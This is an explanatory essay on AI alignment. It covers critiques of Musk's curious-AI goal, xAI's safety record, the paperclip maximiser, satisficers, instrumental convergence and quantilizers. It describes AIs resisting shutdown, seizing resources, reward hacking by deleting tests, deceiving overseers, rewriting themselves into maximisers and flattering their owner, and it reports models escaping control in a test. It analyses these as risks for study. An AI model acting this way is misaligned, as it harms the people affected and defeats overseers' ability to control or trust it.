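Alexander noted that scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their curiosity seldom benefits the flies. An AI might find human suffering more interesting than human happiness, or make half of humanity suffer to compare the two halves. It might also lose interest, as scientists did when they kept colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, then went back to less pleasant experiments once they knew.

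A curious AI might not need living people. Alexander imagined one dissecting a few thousand humans to learn the basic principles and then simulating people, perhaps as crudely as the computer game SimCity simulates its citizens. The AI might also be curious about the wrong part of humans. If fingerprints were the least predictable thing about them, it could grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed everyone nutrient sludge.

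These are only possibilities, and Alexander doesn't estimate how likely each one is. But Musk compares people only with an empty planet. For the AI to keep people around, they would have to be more interesting than anything it could put in their place, as with Schmidhuber's curious AIs.

### Why nobody could train exactly this goal

Alexander's other objection was that xAI couldn't make a maximally curious AI even if one would be safe. Developers shape an AI's behaviour by rewarding some actions and penalising others, and many different goals can lead to the same rewarded actions. Suppose xAI rewards an AI whenever it does something that looks curious. The AI uncovers Mayan cities in Guatemala and sends probes to the moons of Neptune, and it passes every test of curiosity. It might still have learned any of these goals:

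| What the AI might have learned to want | What it might do once it was powerful enough |
|---|---|
| To know the nature and position of every atom in the solar system | Destroy the solar system, because an empty one holds no unknown facts |
| To learn about things that already exist | Stop people from having children, who would only complicate matters |
| To observe whatever is most complex | Replace people with random noise |

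Orseau and colleagues avoided the last problem by defining curiosity as information gain, which noise doesn't provide. But they could write their formula directly into an idealised agent, whereas a developer who trains a model by reward can't be sure that it has learned the formula rather than something that produced the same behaviour during training.

Alexander acknowledged that every AI company has this problem, but he thought Musk's goal would make it harder to solve, because companies can practise on AIs that follow orders. Such AIs are already useful for office work, so developers can find and fix faults in each version before building a more powerful one. It was unclear to Alexander how a maximally curious AI would help in an office. Some researchers also hope to ask a slightly superhuman AI how to make later ones safe, but a curious AI might prefer to study insects rather than help.

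An AI that follows orders has another advantage. Musk could order it to be as curious as possible, then tell it to stop if it started cutting people up. That order wouldn't work if curiosity were the AI's own final goal. Suppose curiosity has a 90% chance of turning out well, worth 10, and a 10% chance of disaster, worth −100. Suppose an order to stop would limit the loss to 5.

Curiosity as a permanent goal: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1

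Curiosity as an order: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−5) = 8.5

The second option is better only if somebody notices the trouble in time and the AI still obeys. It also gives whoever issues the orders a great deal of power, which was the main drawback of Yudkowsky's plan for an AI that does one task at a time. Alexander appreciated that Musk didn't want to be a dictator, but replied that Musk would still be choosing the AI's goal for everyone and couldn't undo the choice if it went badly.

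### The argument in five steps

In February 2026, Musk gave a fuller version of his argument on the podcast Cheeky Pint, in an interview with John Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It runs roughly as follows:

1. To understand the universe, a mind has to be curious and has to exist.
2. Understanding takes intelligence, and probably consciousness. An AI with this goal would therefore want more intelligence, of more kinds, that lasts longer.
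3. A curious AI would want to know where humanity is going, so it would want humanity to continue and expand.
4. Eliminating humanity would gain the AI very little and would lose all the information that humanity could have provided.
5. A deluded mind can't understand the universe, so the AI would have to be rigorously truth-seeking.

Musk concluded that the future would be very good to the degree that Grok kept to this mission. Patel first responded that understanding the universe, spreading intelligence and spreading humans looked like three different aims.

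**Existence and intelligence.** The first two steps are sound, but they don't favour people. They are instances of what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence, so they also give the AI reasons to resist being switched off and to take over resources. Neither requires the intelligence to be human. Musk expects AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in five or six years, and human intelligence to eventually make up less than 1% of the total. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, pointed out that AIs could meet the second requirement without humans, since Musk also expects AIs to be conscious.

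Patel challenged the third step by pointing out that humans are trying to understand the universe too, yet they aren't helping chimpanzees to spread. Musk replied that people could have exterminated chimpanzees but had set up protected zones for them instead. When Patel asked whether that was the best humans could hope for, Musk said he thought Grok would care about expanding human civilisation, and that he would make a point of telling it to.

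If care for humanity followed from curiosity, Musk wouldn't need to add that instruction. The protected zones don't help his argument much either, because in a chimpanzee reserve another species decides how much room the chimpanzees get. People also created the reserves partly because many of them care about chimpanzees, not just out of curiosity, and whether an AI would care about people is the point in dispute. Mowshowitz went further, arguing that the easiest way for an AI to answer the question "Where will humanity go?" is to make sure that humanity goes nowhere.

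**Robots.** Patel accepted that people are more interesting than rocks, but doubted that they are the most interesting thing an AI could make from the same atoms. Musk answered with the fourth step, that eliminating humanity would give an AI only a tiny fraction more robots, all identical to the ones it already had.

A figure Musk cited earlier in the interview gives this some support. He said that Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's energy. Suppose an AI using the Sun's entire output learned 10 billion bits a day, and its learning rose in proportion to its energy use. The sunlight that reaches Earth would then let it learn about 5 bits a day, and it could easily learn more than that from people.

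But this applies only to an AI that already has the rest of the Sun's output. One that still depended on Earth would compete with people for electricity and metal. Patel also pointed out that the robots needn't be identical, since the AI could make a million different varieties. He suggested the AI might leave people on Earth and give the robots their own star systems. Musk didn't claim that people would have any say in this.

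**Scientists who served tyrants.** The fifth step is meant to make the AI honest as well as curious. Patel objected that Soviet and Nazi physicists sought the truth about physics and made real discoveries, but nobody would have wanted them to become more and more powerful. Musk said that people stuck in a political system don't necessarily believe in it, and gave the example of Wernher von Braun, a rocket engineer in Nazi Germany who wanted to go to the Moon rather than make weapons. Patel replied that von Braun helped the Nazis anyway. This is a good objection to the plan, because von Braun's rockets did the same harm whether or not he believed in the Nazi cause.

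Patel then raised a problem with training. Developers reward an AI for solving problems, and it can sometimes earn the reward by cheating, for example by deleting a test that its program would fail. An AI that designed rocket engines too complex for people to check might lie about the design. Musk answered that "reality is the best verifier", since nobody can fool physics. Patel said that an AI could get the physics right and still deceive people. A test firing shows whether the engine works, but not whether the AI told its makers everything it had done. Musk also made a more practical suggestion, to develop tools that trace a mistake or a deception to its origin inside the model, and he praised Anthropic's work on this.

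Musk also thinks that people shouldn't force an AI to lie, because doing so could drive it insane. His example was HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which was ordered to take the astronauts to a monolith and to keep them from knowing about it. HAL worked out that it could obey both orders by delivering them dead. Mowshowitz instead read the story as being about an AI that does what people asked for and not what they wanted. On that reading, it is a warning about Musk's own plan, because "understand the universe" leaves out nearly everything that people want.

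When Patel asked why an AI that was good at physics would care about human consciousness, Musk conceded that "these things are only probabilities, they're not certainties", but he thought trying to give Grok this mission was still better than not trying. For the plan to work, the AI would have to end up with the goal, and the goal would have to be good for people. If each had an independent 50% chance, the chance of both would be only 25%. Musk's comparison also leaves out other options, such as giving the AI a different goal, building an AI that follows orders, or not building superintelligence at all.

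### From wanting a pause to joining the race

In March 2023, less than four months before he launched xAI, Musk signed a call for a six-month pause on some AI development. In the launch discussion, he said he would pause work on digital superintelligence if he could, but that a pause didn't seem realistic. He had been reluctant to start an AI company because the power of such a system worried him.

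By February 2026 Musk had also given up on lasting human control. He told the Cheeky Pint podcast that if there were a million times more machine intelligence than biological intelligence, it would be foolish to assume that people could stay in charge of it. He said they could only try to give it the right values. Mowshowitz gave Musk credit for admitting this, but noted that Musk still planned to build such an AI. Mowshowitz also quoted Rob Bensinger, who argued that people could instead call for an international ban on developing superintelligence.

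Musk's argument for the goal changed less. It included curiosity and truth-seeking from the beginning, but truth-seeking had a larger role by 2026. His main worry about other companies' methods shifted from their programming AIs with moral rules, in 2023, to their making AIs say things they didn't believe in order to be politically correct, in 2026.

In July 2026, Musk told the editor of The Economist that he still worried about AI's risks but had moved from fear to optimism. He said that "all roads lead to acceleration of AI", and that one could be sad about it or join the club (The News International, *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis*, 2026). He recorded the interview the day before OpenAI revealed that some of its models had escaped human control during a security test and hacked into a start-up.

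The following month, Musk told staff at Cursor, a maker of programming tools that SpaceX had bought, that AI would inevitably become impossible to control and that SpaceX therefore had to build it before other companies did. Landymore objected in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (2026) that if nobody can control the AI, it makes no difference who builds it first. It could make a difference if the first builder got to choose the AI's values, which is what Musk had proposed in February. But that requires a reliable way to install them, and Musk hasn't shown that he has one. Yudkowsky reasoned similarly in 1998, when he wanted to build a seed AI before anyone could cause a disaster with nanotechnology.

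On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down because he worried that recursive self-improvement could outrun their ability to control their models (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Musk's entire response was "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*), which doesn't commit xAI to anything. The response is closer to what he said in 2023, that he would like to pause but didn't expect it to happen, than to his speech at Cursor a few weeks before Amodei's call.

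He was a little more specific in October, in an interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson. He proposed that the leading AI companies talk every week and let competitors test each new model for a week before its release, according to TMTPost's *马斯克最新访谈*, a Chinese-language selection from the interview. That might catch a dangerous model, but it wouldn't slow development much.

In the same interview, Musk repeated that a curious AI would want to foster humanity to see how it develops. He then said that an AI thousands or millions of times more intelligent than people probably wouldn't care about them, and might leave them alone much as humans leave chimpanzees in their habitat. In February, Musk had offered the chimpanzees' survival as reassurance and said that Grok would do better. By October, he was describing a life like the chimpanzees' as a likely outcome. The two statements are compatible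 only if the first is about an AI with Musk's chosen goal and the second is about AIs in general. In that case, his hopes for humanity depend on xAI giving its AI that goal.

### What xAI has asked of Grok

xAI has been part of SpaceX since February 2026, and its published documents treat understanding the universe as the company's mission. In August 2025, xAI (2025) opened its Risk Management Framework, a statement of how it handles serious dangers, by saying that it develops AI models "to help us all to better understand the universe". xAI (2025) kept this wording in the December version. By June 2026, xAI (2026) had changed it to understanding the universe "through maximally truth-seeking and helpful AI".

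In all three versions the AI is a means for people to understand the universe, and it could serve that purpose even if it only answered their questions and wanted nothing for itself. Mowshowitz had pointed out that the mission requires humans if it means that humans should understand the universe, but not if understanding by any mind would count. xAI's 2025 wording has the first meaning, while Musk's argument on the podcast relies on the second.

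The 2026 framework also differs from Musk on loss of control, which xAI defines as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Musk had said four months earlier that this was bound to happen with a sufficiently intelligent AI. xAI lists it among four main areas of risk but calls the exact scenarios speculative. The company's precautions are human oversight, training against deception and flattery, and tests in closed environments, and it may shut a system down completely if leaving it running would be too dangerous. None of these measures relies on the AI finding people interesting. The shutdown option is close to Alexander's advice to keep an AI that obeys when someone tells it to stop.

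The training is conventional too. According to xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026), the company first trained the model on a large dataset that included public text, and then on examples and rewards. Much of the later training was on office work, programming, web development and computer-aided design. xAI describes no training for curiosity, and neither the model card nor the June framework gives Grok the goal of understanding the universe. The closest thing is a set of standing instructions that steer Grok towards honesty and truth-seeking in its answers.

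We therefore can't learn from Grok whether a maximally curious AI would protect people, but it does offer some evidence on whether xAI can train a model to be truthful, which should be the easier part of the plan. The early evidence was poor. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without publishing any safety tests. Its framework the following month allowed the release of a model only if it was dishonest in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, which tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure to lie. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique from the time, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the kind of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe. This limit was also loose, given that Musk thinks lying could drive an AI insane.

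A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model that was dishonest in 71.9% of cases, as the same critique notes in a postscript. xAI explained that the model was less capable than Grok 4 in dangerous fields and that few people would use it as a general assistant. The June 2026 framework gives no figure for acceptable dishonesty.

Grok also failed outside the tests. It has claimed that Musk is more intelligent than Einstein and fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Has Changed His Mission Statement*. In February 2026, former employees told reporters that nothing was left of xAI's safety team. Musk replied that safety was everyone's job, and that a separate department would be powerless and exist to reassure outsiders. Mowshowitz, who collected these statements, answered that even if safety is everyone's job, some people still need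 to work on it full-time.

Grok's more recent scores are far better, but Grok 4.6 did slightly worse than the previous version on three of xAI's own tests. Lower scores are better in each row.

| What the test measures | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Making unsupported or invented claims | 0.98% | 1.7% |
| Lying under pressure | 0.67% | 1.90% |
| Giving up a correct answer because the user insists on a wrong one | 0.01% | 0.04% |

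The second row uses a corrected version of MASK that doesn't count obvious role-play as lying, so its figures aren't comparable with those from 2025. The increases are small, but Grok 4.6 was xAI's most capable model at the time. Musk argues that an AI has to be truth-seeking to discover physics or design machines that work. Grok 4.6 improved at engineering but became slightly less truthful in conversation, which is the kind of gap Patel had in mind.

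xAI already uses Grok to help improve Grok. Grok 4.5 models produced some of the examples that the company used to train Grok 4.6. In another trial, engineers asked an early version of Grok 4.6 to make its own chat replies faster. It was free to experiment, but it had to check that each change produced a real gain before proposing it. In five hours it worked through 297 possible changes and proposed seven. xAI adopted three of them, which together raised the speed at which the system processes prompts by 3.1% and the speed at which it writes replies by 1.5%. An AI could do this job equally well whether it wanted to understand the universe or only to finish the job.

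## Why a small task can still lead to unlimited effort

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that an AI may never run out of things to do, even if its job has an end. Such a job seems safer than a mission to understand the universe because the AI should eventually finish it. One of his examples is an AI with the goal of making at least one million paperclips. It gains nothing from having more than a million, yet it might go on working forever.

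### A million paperclips

The AI's utility is 1 if at least a million paperclips exist and 0 otherwise, so its expected utility is the probability that at least a million exist. Even after counting a million, the AI can't be completely sure, because it may have miscounted, a sensor may be faulty, or some clips may be too bent to qualify. Suppose that each time it recounts the clips and replaces any missing ones, it removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt.

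| Recounts | Probability of success | Gain from the latest recount |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.009 |
| 3 | 0.9999 | 0.0009 |
| 4 | 0.99999 | 0.00009 |
| 5 | 0.999999 | 0.000009 |
| 6 | 0.9999999 | 0.0000009 |

The sixth recount is worth only 0.0000009 of the whole job, and most people would have stopped long before it. But the AI's utility function doesn't include time, electricity or steel, so using them doesn't lower its utility. A maximiser therefore does the sixth recount, and then a seventh, because each one still adds a little expected utility.

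Recounting takes the fewest resources, but the AI could also reduce its doubt by making spare paperclips, building better instruments, or, as Bostrom suggested, building more and more computers to look for some obscure way in which it might have failed. Changing the goal to exactly one million paperclips would rule out the spares but not the computers. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) describes a similar case, an AI that has to clean the dust from exactly one room. It might take everything in the room apart to avoid missing a speck. If its goal includes protecting the furniture, it might still use up a large share of the world's resources rechecking its work.

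The argument depends on the assumptions that the AI is a maximiser, that it can always raise its chance of success a little further, and that its objective does not penalise effort. The result is dangerous as well as wasteful only if taking resources or power from people is one way to raise that chance.

### Putting a price on effort

Suppose the designers subtract a small cost, c, for each recount. If the AI makes n recounts and ends up with a probability p of success, its expected utility is now:

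p − c × n

If each recount carries a penalty of 0.001, the AI stops after two, because a third would gain only 0.0009. If the penalty is one millionth, it stops after five.

A penalty on each unit of effort also limits the total effort. The AI can score 0 by doing nothing, and success is worth only 1, so it will never choose a plan with an expected penalty above 1. If the penalty is 0.001 per unit, the AI will use at most 1,000 units on average, however capable it is.

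Penalising effort works only if the penalty covers everything the AI does. If the designers penalise only the electricity recorded on the AI's own meter, it can use someone else's electricity or build a second machine to do the counting. An effort penalty also doesn't account for harm. If making the paperclips would incur a penalty of 0.2 and stealing them from a warehouse would incur 0.01, the AI has a reason to steal them. This is one reason for proposals to penalise an AI's impact on the world as well as its effort.

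### Settling for good enough

Even without a penalty for effort, a satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 may stop as soon as it is 95% sure that a million paperclips exist. But it may also keep recounting them, because another recount would still leave it above the threshold.

An AI that must make some paperclips with at least a 95% chance of success can choose any plan that meets this threshold. Suppose ordering them from a supplier has a 96% chance of success, making them in a workshop has a 97% chance, and seizing every steel mill in the country has a 99.9999% chance. All three plans pass, so the AI's choice depends on how its program searches. If it considers cheap plans first, it will place the order. If it finds the plan most likely to succeed and then checks it against the threshold, it will seize the mills. Bostrom warned that the modest plan may come to mind first for a person but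 not for a machine. Raising the threshold to 98% makes things worse, since only the seizure would pass. Quantilizers, which choose at random from the better plans, are one attempt to deal with this problem.

Armstrong raised a further problem in 2011. He described a satisficer whose utility is the number of paperclips it makes and whose threshold is nine. It can stop making and counting paperclips once it is 90% sure it has made ten, since 0.9 × 10 = 9. But if it can rewrite its own program, it can also reach nine by becoming a maximiser.

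A satisficer sometimes passes over the best action, which a maximiser never does. If both have the same utility function, then:

expected utility with a maximiser in charge ≥ expected utility with a satisficer in charge

So if the satisficer has any plan that reaches the threshold, it should also be able to reach it by turning itself into a maximiser or by building a separate maximiser to do the job. For a self-improving program, turning itself into a maximiser could be easier than planning the job, because it might have to change only the code that compares plans with the threshold. Armstrong concluded that designers should assume satisficers are as dangerous as maximisers unless they can block every version of this trick.

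The inequality shows that a satisficer can become a maximiser, but not that it will, since it gains nothing from exceeding its threshold. Armstrong's conclusion needs the extra assumption that the AI picks whatever plan is easiest to find or carry out, which is plausible for a program with limited computing time but isn't part of the definition of a satisficer. Armstrong also allowed an exception for cases where others punish an agent for being a maximiser. For example, if people would switch off any AI they caught making this change, becoming a maximiser might no longer meet the threshold.

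### Minsky and the Riemann hypothesis

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook credits Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, with an older example in which the task is to answer a single question. An AI designed to settle the Riemann hypothesis takes over all the Earth's resources to build more powerful computers. In Bostrom's version, which Williams (2026) recalls in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the AI turns the whole solar system into computing hardware. Yudkowsky had already discussed a similar story in 2001.

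The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Settling it is a small task in the sense that a proof or a disproof would complete it. But an AI that hasn't found either has much more to gain from extra resources than one recounting its paperclips. If it has a 50% chance of success with one data centre and a 60% chance with every computer on Earth, taking the computers is worth 0.1, compared with 0.0000009 for the sixth recount.

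In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an employee had asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. The Korea Daily's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) identifies the employee as Jarred Sumner, a software developer with no advanced training in mathematics. After 650 of Claude's ideas had failed, Sumner typed a prompt of three everyday words. Claude then used about 60 sub-agents, AI helpers that work under a main agent, and ran thousands of commands. In a day and a half, it proved a related result, raising the share of zeros known to obey the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. The hypothesis itself was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago", according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*.

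On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement. Alpöge describes a long collaboration rather than a single instruction. He thought of combining two approaches that worked in a simpler setting and guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. Near the end, Claude "far outpaced" him. His timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November.

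Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge didn't disclose how much of Anthropic's computing power they used. It may have been far more than an individual could afford, but it was no more than one company had available.

So settling the hypothesis didn't require a planet's resources, contrary to one detail of Minsky's example. But his main concern was what an AI might do if it wanted the answer above everything else and could take whatever it liked. The November proof doesn't test this, because Alpöge directed the work and Anthropic controlled the computers.

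The failed attempt in August is more informative. Claude stopped with a partial result while the hypothesis was still open, whereas Minsky's AI would have continued. Claude also increased its effort after a person prompted it. This is some evidence that a model can be very good at mathematics without putting a proof above everything else. It is weak evidence about what the same model would do with more freedom, and other AI agents have overstepped their instructions on much more ordinary jobs. Minsky also suggested only that an AI might pursue a proof without limit, so one AI that didn't do so can't refute him.

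Checking the proof resembles the paperclip recounts. Alpöge released it in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports compiling all 175,187 files, listing the assumptions behind the theorems, rechecking every file with Lean's core checking program, and then using a second, independently written checker. These checks found no errors. Williams notes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs at once. That is enough for mathematicians, but a maximiser trying to make the chance of a correct proof as high as possible would have a reason to write another checker.

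The proof's length is a harmless example of what can happen when nothing penalizes extra effort. Lean accepts or rejects a proof regardless of its length. Alpöge and Claude's proof ran to about 17 million lines, which Anthropic researchers later cut to roughly 76,000, according to The Korea Daily. Alpöge had also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, but Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that this figure was a joke and the actual length was 60,000 pages. Alpöge had made the written version long on purpose because he found big numbers funny.

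Yudkowsky took the proof as a warning about what AI can do. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, he called the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. Williams considers this possible, but thinks the skill may not extend far beyond fields such as mathematics and programming. If Yudkowsky is right, an AI that could seize the world's computers may be closer than it seemed, though the proof doesn't show whether such an AI would want to.

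### Does more power always help?

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis implies that resources and power would help with most goals, including small tasks. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow separates the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals from the claim that superintelligent agents will therefore pursue it. He tested the reasoning by asking what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were chosen at random.

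An agent can either seize a steel mill or leave it alone. If its desires are random and each choice leads to a single outcome, it is equally likely to prefer either choice. But if seizing the mill would let it choose among three outcomes later, while leaving it alone still leads to one, there is a 75% chance that its favorite outcome requires seizing the mill. Gallow found tendencies to keep options open, preserve one's present desires and leave less to chance. He found no general tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as self-improvement and acquiring resources, and concluded that the thesis gives at best weak support to the idea that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

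If Gallow is right, nobody can assume that an AI will want more resources just because it has a goal. But Bostrom's paperclip AI has a specific goal rather than a random one, and the calculation for that goal still holds. The AI also recounts its paperclips only to leave less to chance.

David Thorstad, another philosopher, objects that even if power would help an AI achieve its goals, it doesn't follow that the AI will pursue power, let alone enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Similarly, money would help most people with most of their plans, but very few people rob banks to get it.

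An ideal maximiser will seize power if that is the best way to improve its chances. Thorstad's objection therefore works only if real AIs aren't maximisers, or if seizing power isn't the best way to do the job. The second is quite likely for a small task. After five recounts, the paperclip AI has a 0.999999 chance of success, so taking over the world could add at most 0.000001. If the chance that people would fight back and destroy the paperclips is more than one in a million, the AI does better to keep counting.

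An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible might accept far worse odds of winning than one that wanted only a million, because it could gain a planet's worth of paperclips. A ceiling on utility therefore gives some protection, but much less if the AI is almost certain to win or expects people to stop it before it has made its million.

### Would an AI fear its own successor?

Salib accepts instrumental convergence and applies it to an AI deciding whether to build a more capable one. Like people, that AI has reason to fear a more capable AI whose goals differ from its own. He concludes that many AIs able to improve themselves would choose not to.

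One danger is that a paperclip AI will compete with its successor for steel. This happens if the AI gets credit only for the clips it makes itself and gives its successor the same kind of goal. Bostrom's AI doesn't have this problem, because its goal is only for a million paperclips to exist, no matter who makes them.

The successor could also learn the wrong goal. Salib imagines an AI that was rewarded for making paperclips and came to care about bending metal into the right shape. It trains a successor with the same rewards, but the successor discovers that casting is faster than bending and comes to care about casting. The successor makes more paperclips than the first AI, but it is a failure by the first AI's standards, and the two may fight over the metal.

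Salib cites an experiment with a similar result. Researchers rewarded an AI for opening locked chests, each of which used up one key, and during training there were always more chests than keys. They then put it in a setting with twice as many keys as chests. The AI had learned to value the keys themselves, so it collected every key before opening the last chest, even though half the keys were useless. An AI that wanted to pass its real goals to a successor would first have to find them among billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Salib argues that this would be about as hard for the AI as it is for people.

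This may give Armstrong's satisficer a reason to stay as it is. Suppose its threshold is 0.95, and turning itself into a maximiser has a 10% chance of changing its goal to one that produces no paperclips. Even if the maximiser would otherwise be certain to succeed, the plan's expected utility is only 0.9, which is below the threshold. The risk would be much smaller if the AI could edit one line of code and leave the rest alone. Salib's argument is strongest when self-improvement means new training. He thinks faster hardware would be fairly low-risk, though he suspects even this could change what an AI wants.

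Salib argues that an AI would pause before improving itself if it recognised the danger from a successor before it knew how to give that successor the right goals. If it learned how to do that first, it could improve itself as far as possible without stopping. Salib expects AIs to recognise the danger first, since nobody can reliably solve a problem without knowing that it exists. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time around human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". Competition could still push AIs into improving themselves, as it does with people, but he thinks AIs may find it easier than people do to cooperate and refuse.

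The pause in self-improvement might still end badly for people, because it ends when the AI can make successors that share its own goals, which may differ from human goals. The argument also applies only to self-improvement. An AI that judged every possible successor too risky to build could still fill a country with ordinary counting machines to check that it had made a million paperclips.

People can also improve an AI themselves, whatever the AI would prefer, as xAI did when it used Grok 4.5 to help train Grok 4.6. A model used this way may have no lasting goal that a successor could threaten.

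## Designs that limit effort, impact or time

A maximiser may work forever on a task that can be finished, and a satisficer may turn itself into a maximiser. Some researchers have therefore tried to limit how an agent chooses its actions, as well as what it wants. Their agents pick at random from actions people trust, are penalised for side effects, aim for a range of results, or are indifferent to how long they run. The hardest case for all of these designs is an agent that can rewrite itself or build a successor, because the limit may not carry over.

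### Why more search can give worse results

The general case for such limits comes from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) gives the example of an AI that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners by going in circles to collect points, and never finished the race.

Suppose a program scores plans from 0 to 10 and is usually right to within a point. One plan in 10,000 is worthless, but the program mistakenly gives it 100. If the program takes the best of ten random plans, there is a 0.1% chance that they include such a plan. If it takes the best of 100,000, it will almost certainly find one and choose it.

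Maier and colleagues review mathematical results showing that optimisation stays useful if extreme real gains are more common than extreme errors. If extreme errors are more common, further optimisation becomes useless and then harmful. The proofs cover only certain families of probability distributions. Maier and colleagues think the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because people care about many things that no formula captures. They want developers to limit optimisation, either by stopping training early or by restricting what the model can represent, because nobody can find in advance the point where more optimisation stops helping.

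The argument is a reason for caution, but developers can't use it to set a limit on optimisation unless they know where the breaking point is. It also concerns training, whereas most of the designs below limit what an agent does after training.

### Choosing at random from trusted actions

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced the quantilizer, designed by Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the institute. It starts with a set of actions that people trust, such as the trades a human stockbroker might make, and the probability that the broker would make each one. The agent ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q, and chooses among them at random, in proportion to their original probabilities. With q = 1, it imitates the broker. As q shrinks, it gets closer to always picking the best trade the broker might have made.

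*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely safe, but searching as hard as possible for the best apple with a faulty test may turn up the rotten one. If the heap has 10,000 apples, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks at random from the 100 that score highest on the test, so its chance of taking the rotten apple is at most 1%.

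The same reasoning gives a general guarantee. Let γ(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted set and c(a) the harm it does, which is never less than zero. The quantilizer discards all but a fraction q of the total probability and scales up the rest to fill the gap, so it chooses any given action with a probability of at most γ(a)/q. Adding up the harm over all actions gives:

expected harm ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q) × c(a) = (1/q) × expected harm of the trusted set

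If a human broker has a one-in-a-million chance each day of crashing the market, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a one-in-10,000 chance each day. This holds no matter how badly the designers specified the goal, as a comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* points out. But the daily risks add up, and over 10,000 days the bound reaches 10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1, so it no longer limits the risk. The broker's risk over the same period is about 1%. Running 10,000 copies of the program would bring the bound to 1 in a single day, instead of the roughly 40 years of trading that one copy would need.

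Quantilizers can be even riskier when their decisions build on one another. Suppose a buyer gives one steel order in ten to the largest supplier. The chance of the buyer placing five such orders in a row is one in 100,000, but a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could place all five with certainty. Together the orders might corner the market, even though no single order would look odd. MIRI reports that Taylor found quantilizers behaved poorly in repeated games. A designer could have the agent choose among whole plans rather than single actions, but would then need to know how likely a person is to follow each plan.

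Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considered actions that can have hidden benefits as well as hidden harms. For example, a person might be equally likely to take any of 100 actions. The utility function misses 1,000 units of harm from one and 1,000 units of good from another, and the rest have no hidden effects. The hidden harm and good of the person's choice cancel out on average. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 keeps only one action, and it may be the harmful one. Carey proved that if hidden harm and hidden good are both unlimited, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

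Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple video games. In each, the program learned from recordings of people playing and received a score that only partly matched what the designer wanted.

| Game | Score the program received | What the maximiser did | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car was | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish | Somewhat worse |
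| Hopper | How far the figure leaned forward | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at q = 0.01, little different at larger values |
| Video Pinball | Points, with no penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

The quantilizers beat the maximiser in all three games when judged by the designer's real standard. This is good evidence against maximising a faulty score but much weaker evidence for quantilizing, because plain imitation did better in two of the games. The guarantee strictly applied only to Video Pinball, where imitation also beat the quantilizers.

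Armstrong argues that a satisficer may build a maximiser to do its job. A quantilizer has some protection against this problem. MIRI notes that a quantilizer will rarely build a maximiser if doing so is bizarre by the standards of the trusted set. This protection depends on whose actions are in the set. A quantilizer that imitated AI researchers would treat building a stronger optimiser as normal work, since they regularly write powerful optimising programs and people such as stockbrokers seldom do. The protection is therefore weakest for the kind of agent most likely to improve itself.

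A quantilizer's safety has to come from its trusted set, because random choice alone wouldn't help. Alexander Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends its results on power-seeking to quantilizers that draw evenly from every available outcome. If most outcomes require the agent to stay switched on, most goals will lead such an agent to stay on. According to the research organisation Forethought, how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

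### Charging the agent for side effects

An AI can do a great deal of harm with very little effort, so some researchers penalise its effects on the world. The difficulty is deciding which effects count, since everything an agent does changes something. Turner's method, attainable utility preservation, avoids writing a list. It gives the agent a few extra goals, which can be random, and measures how much each action changes the agent's ability to achieve them:

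adjusted reward = reward − λ × average change in ability, compared with doing nothing

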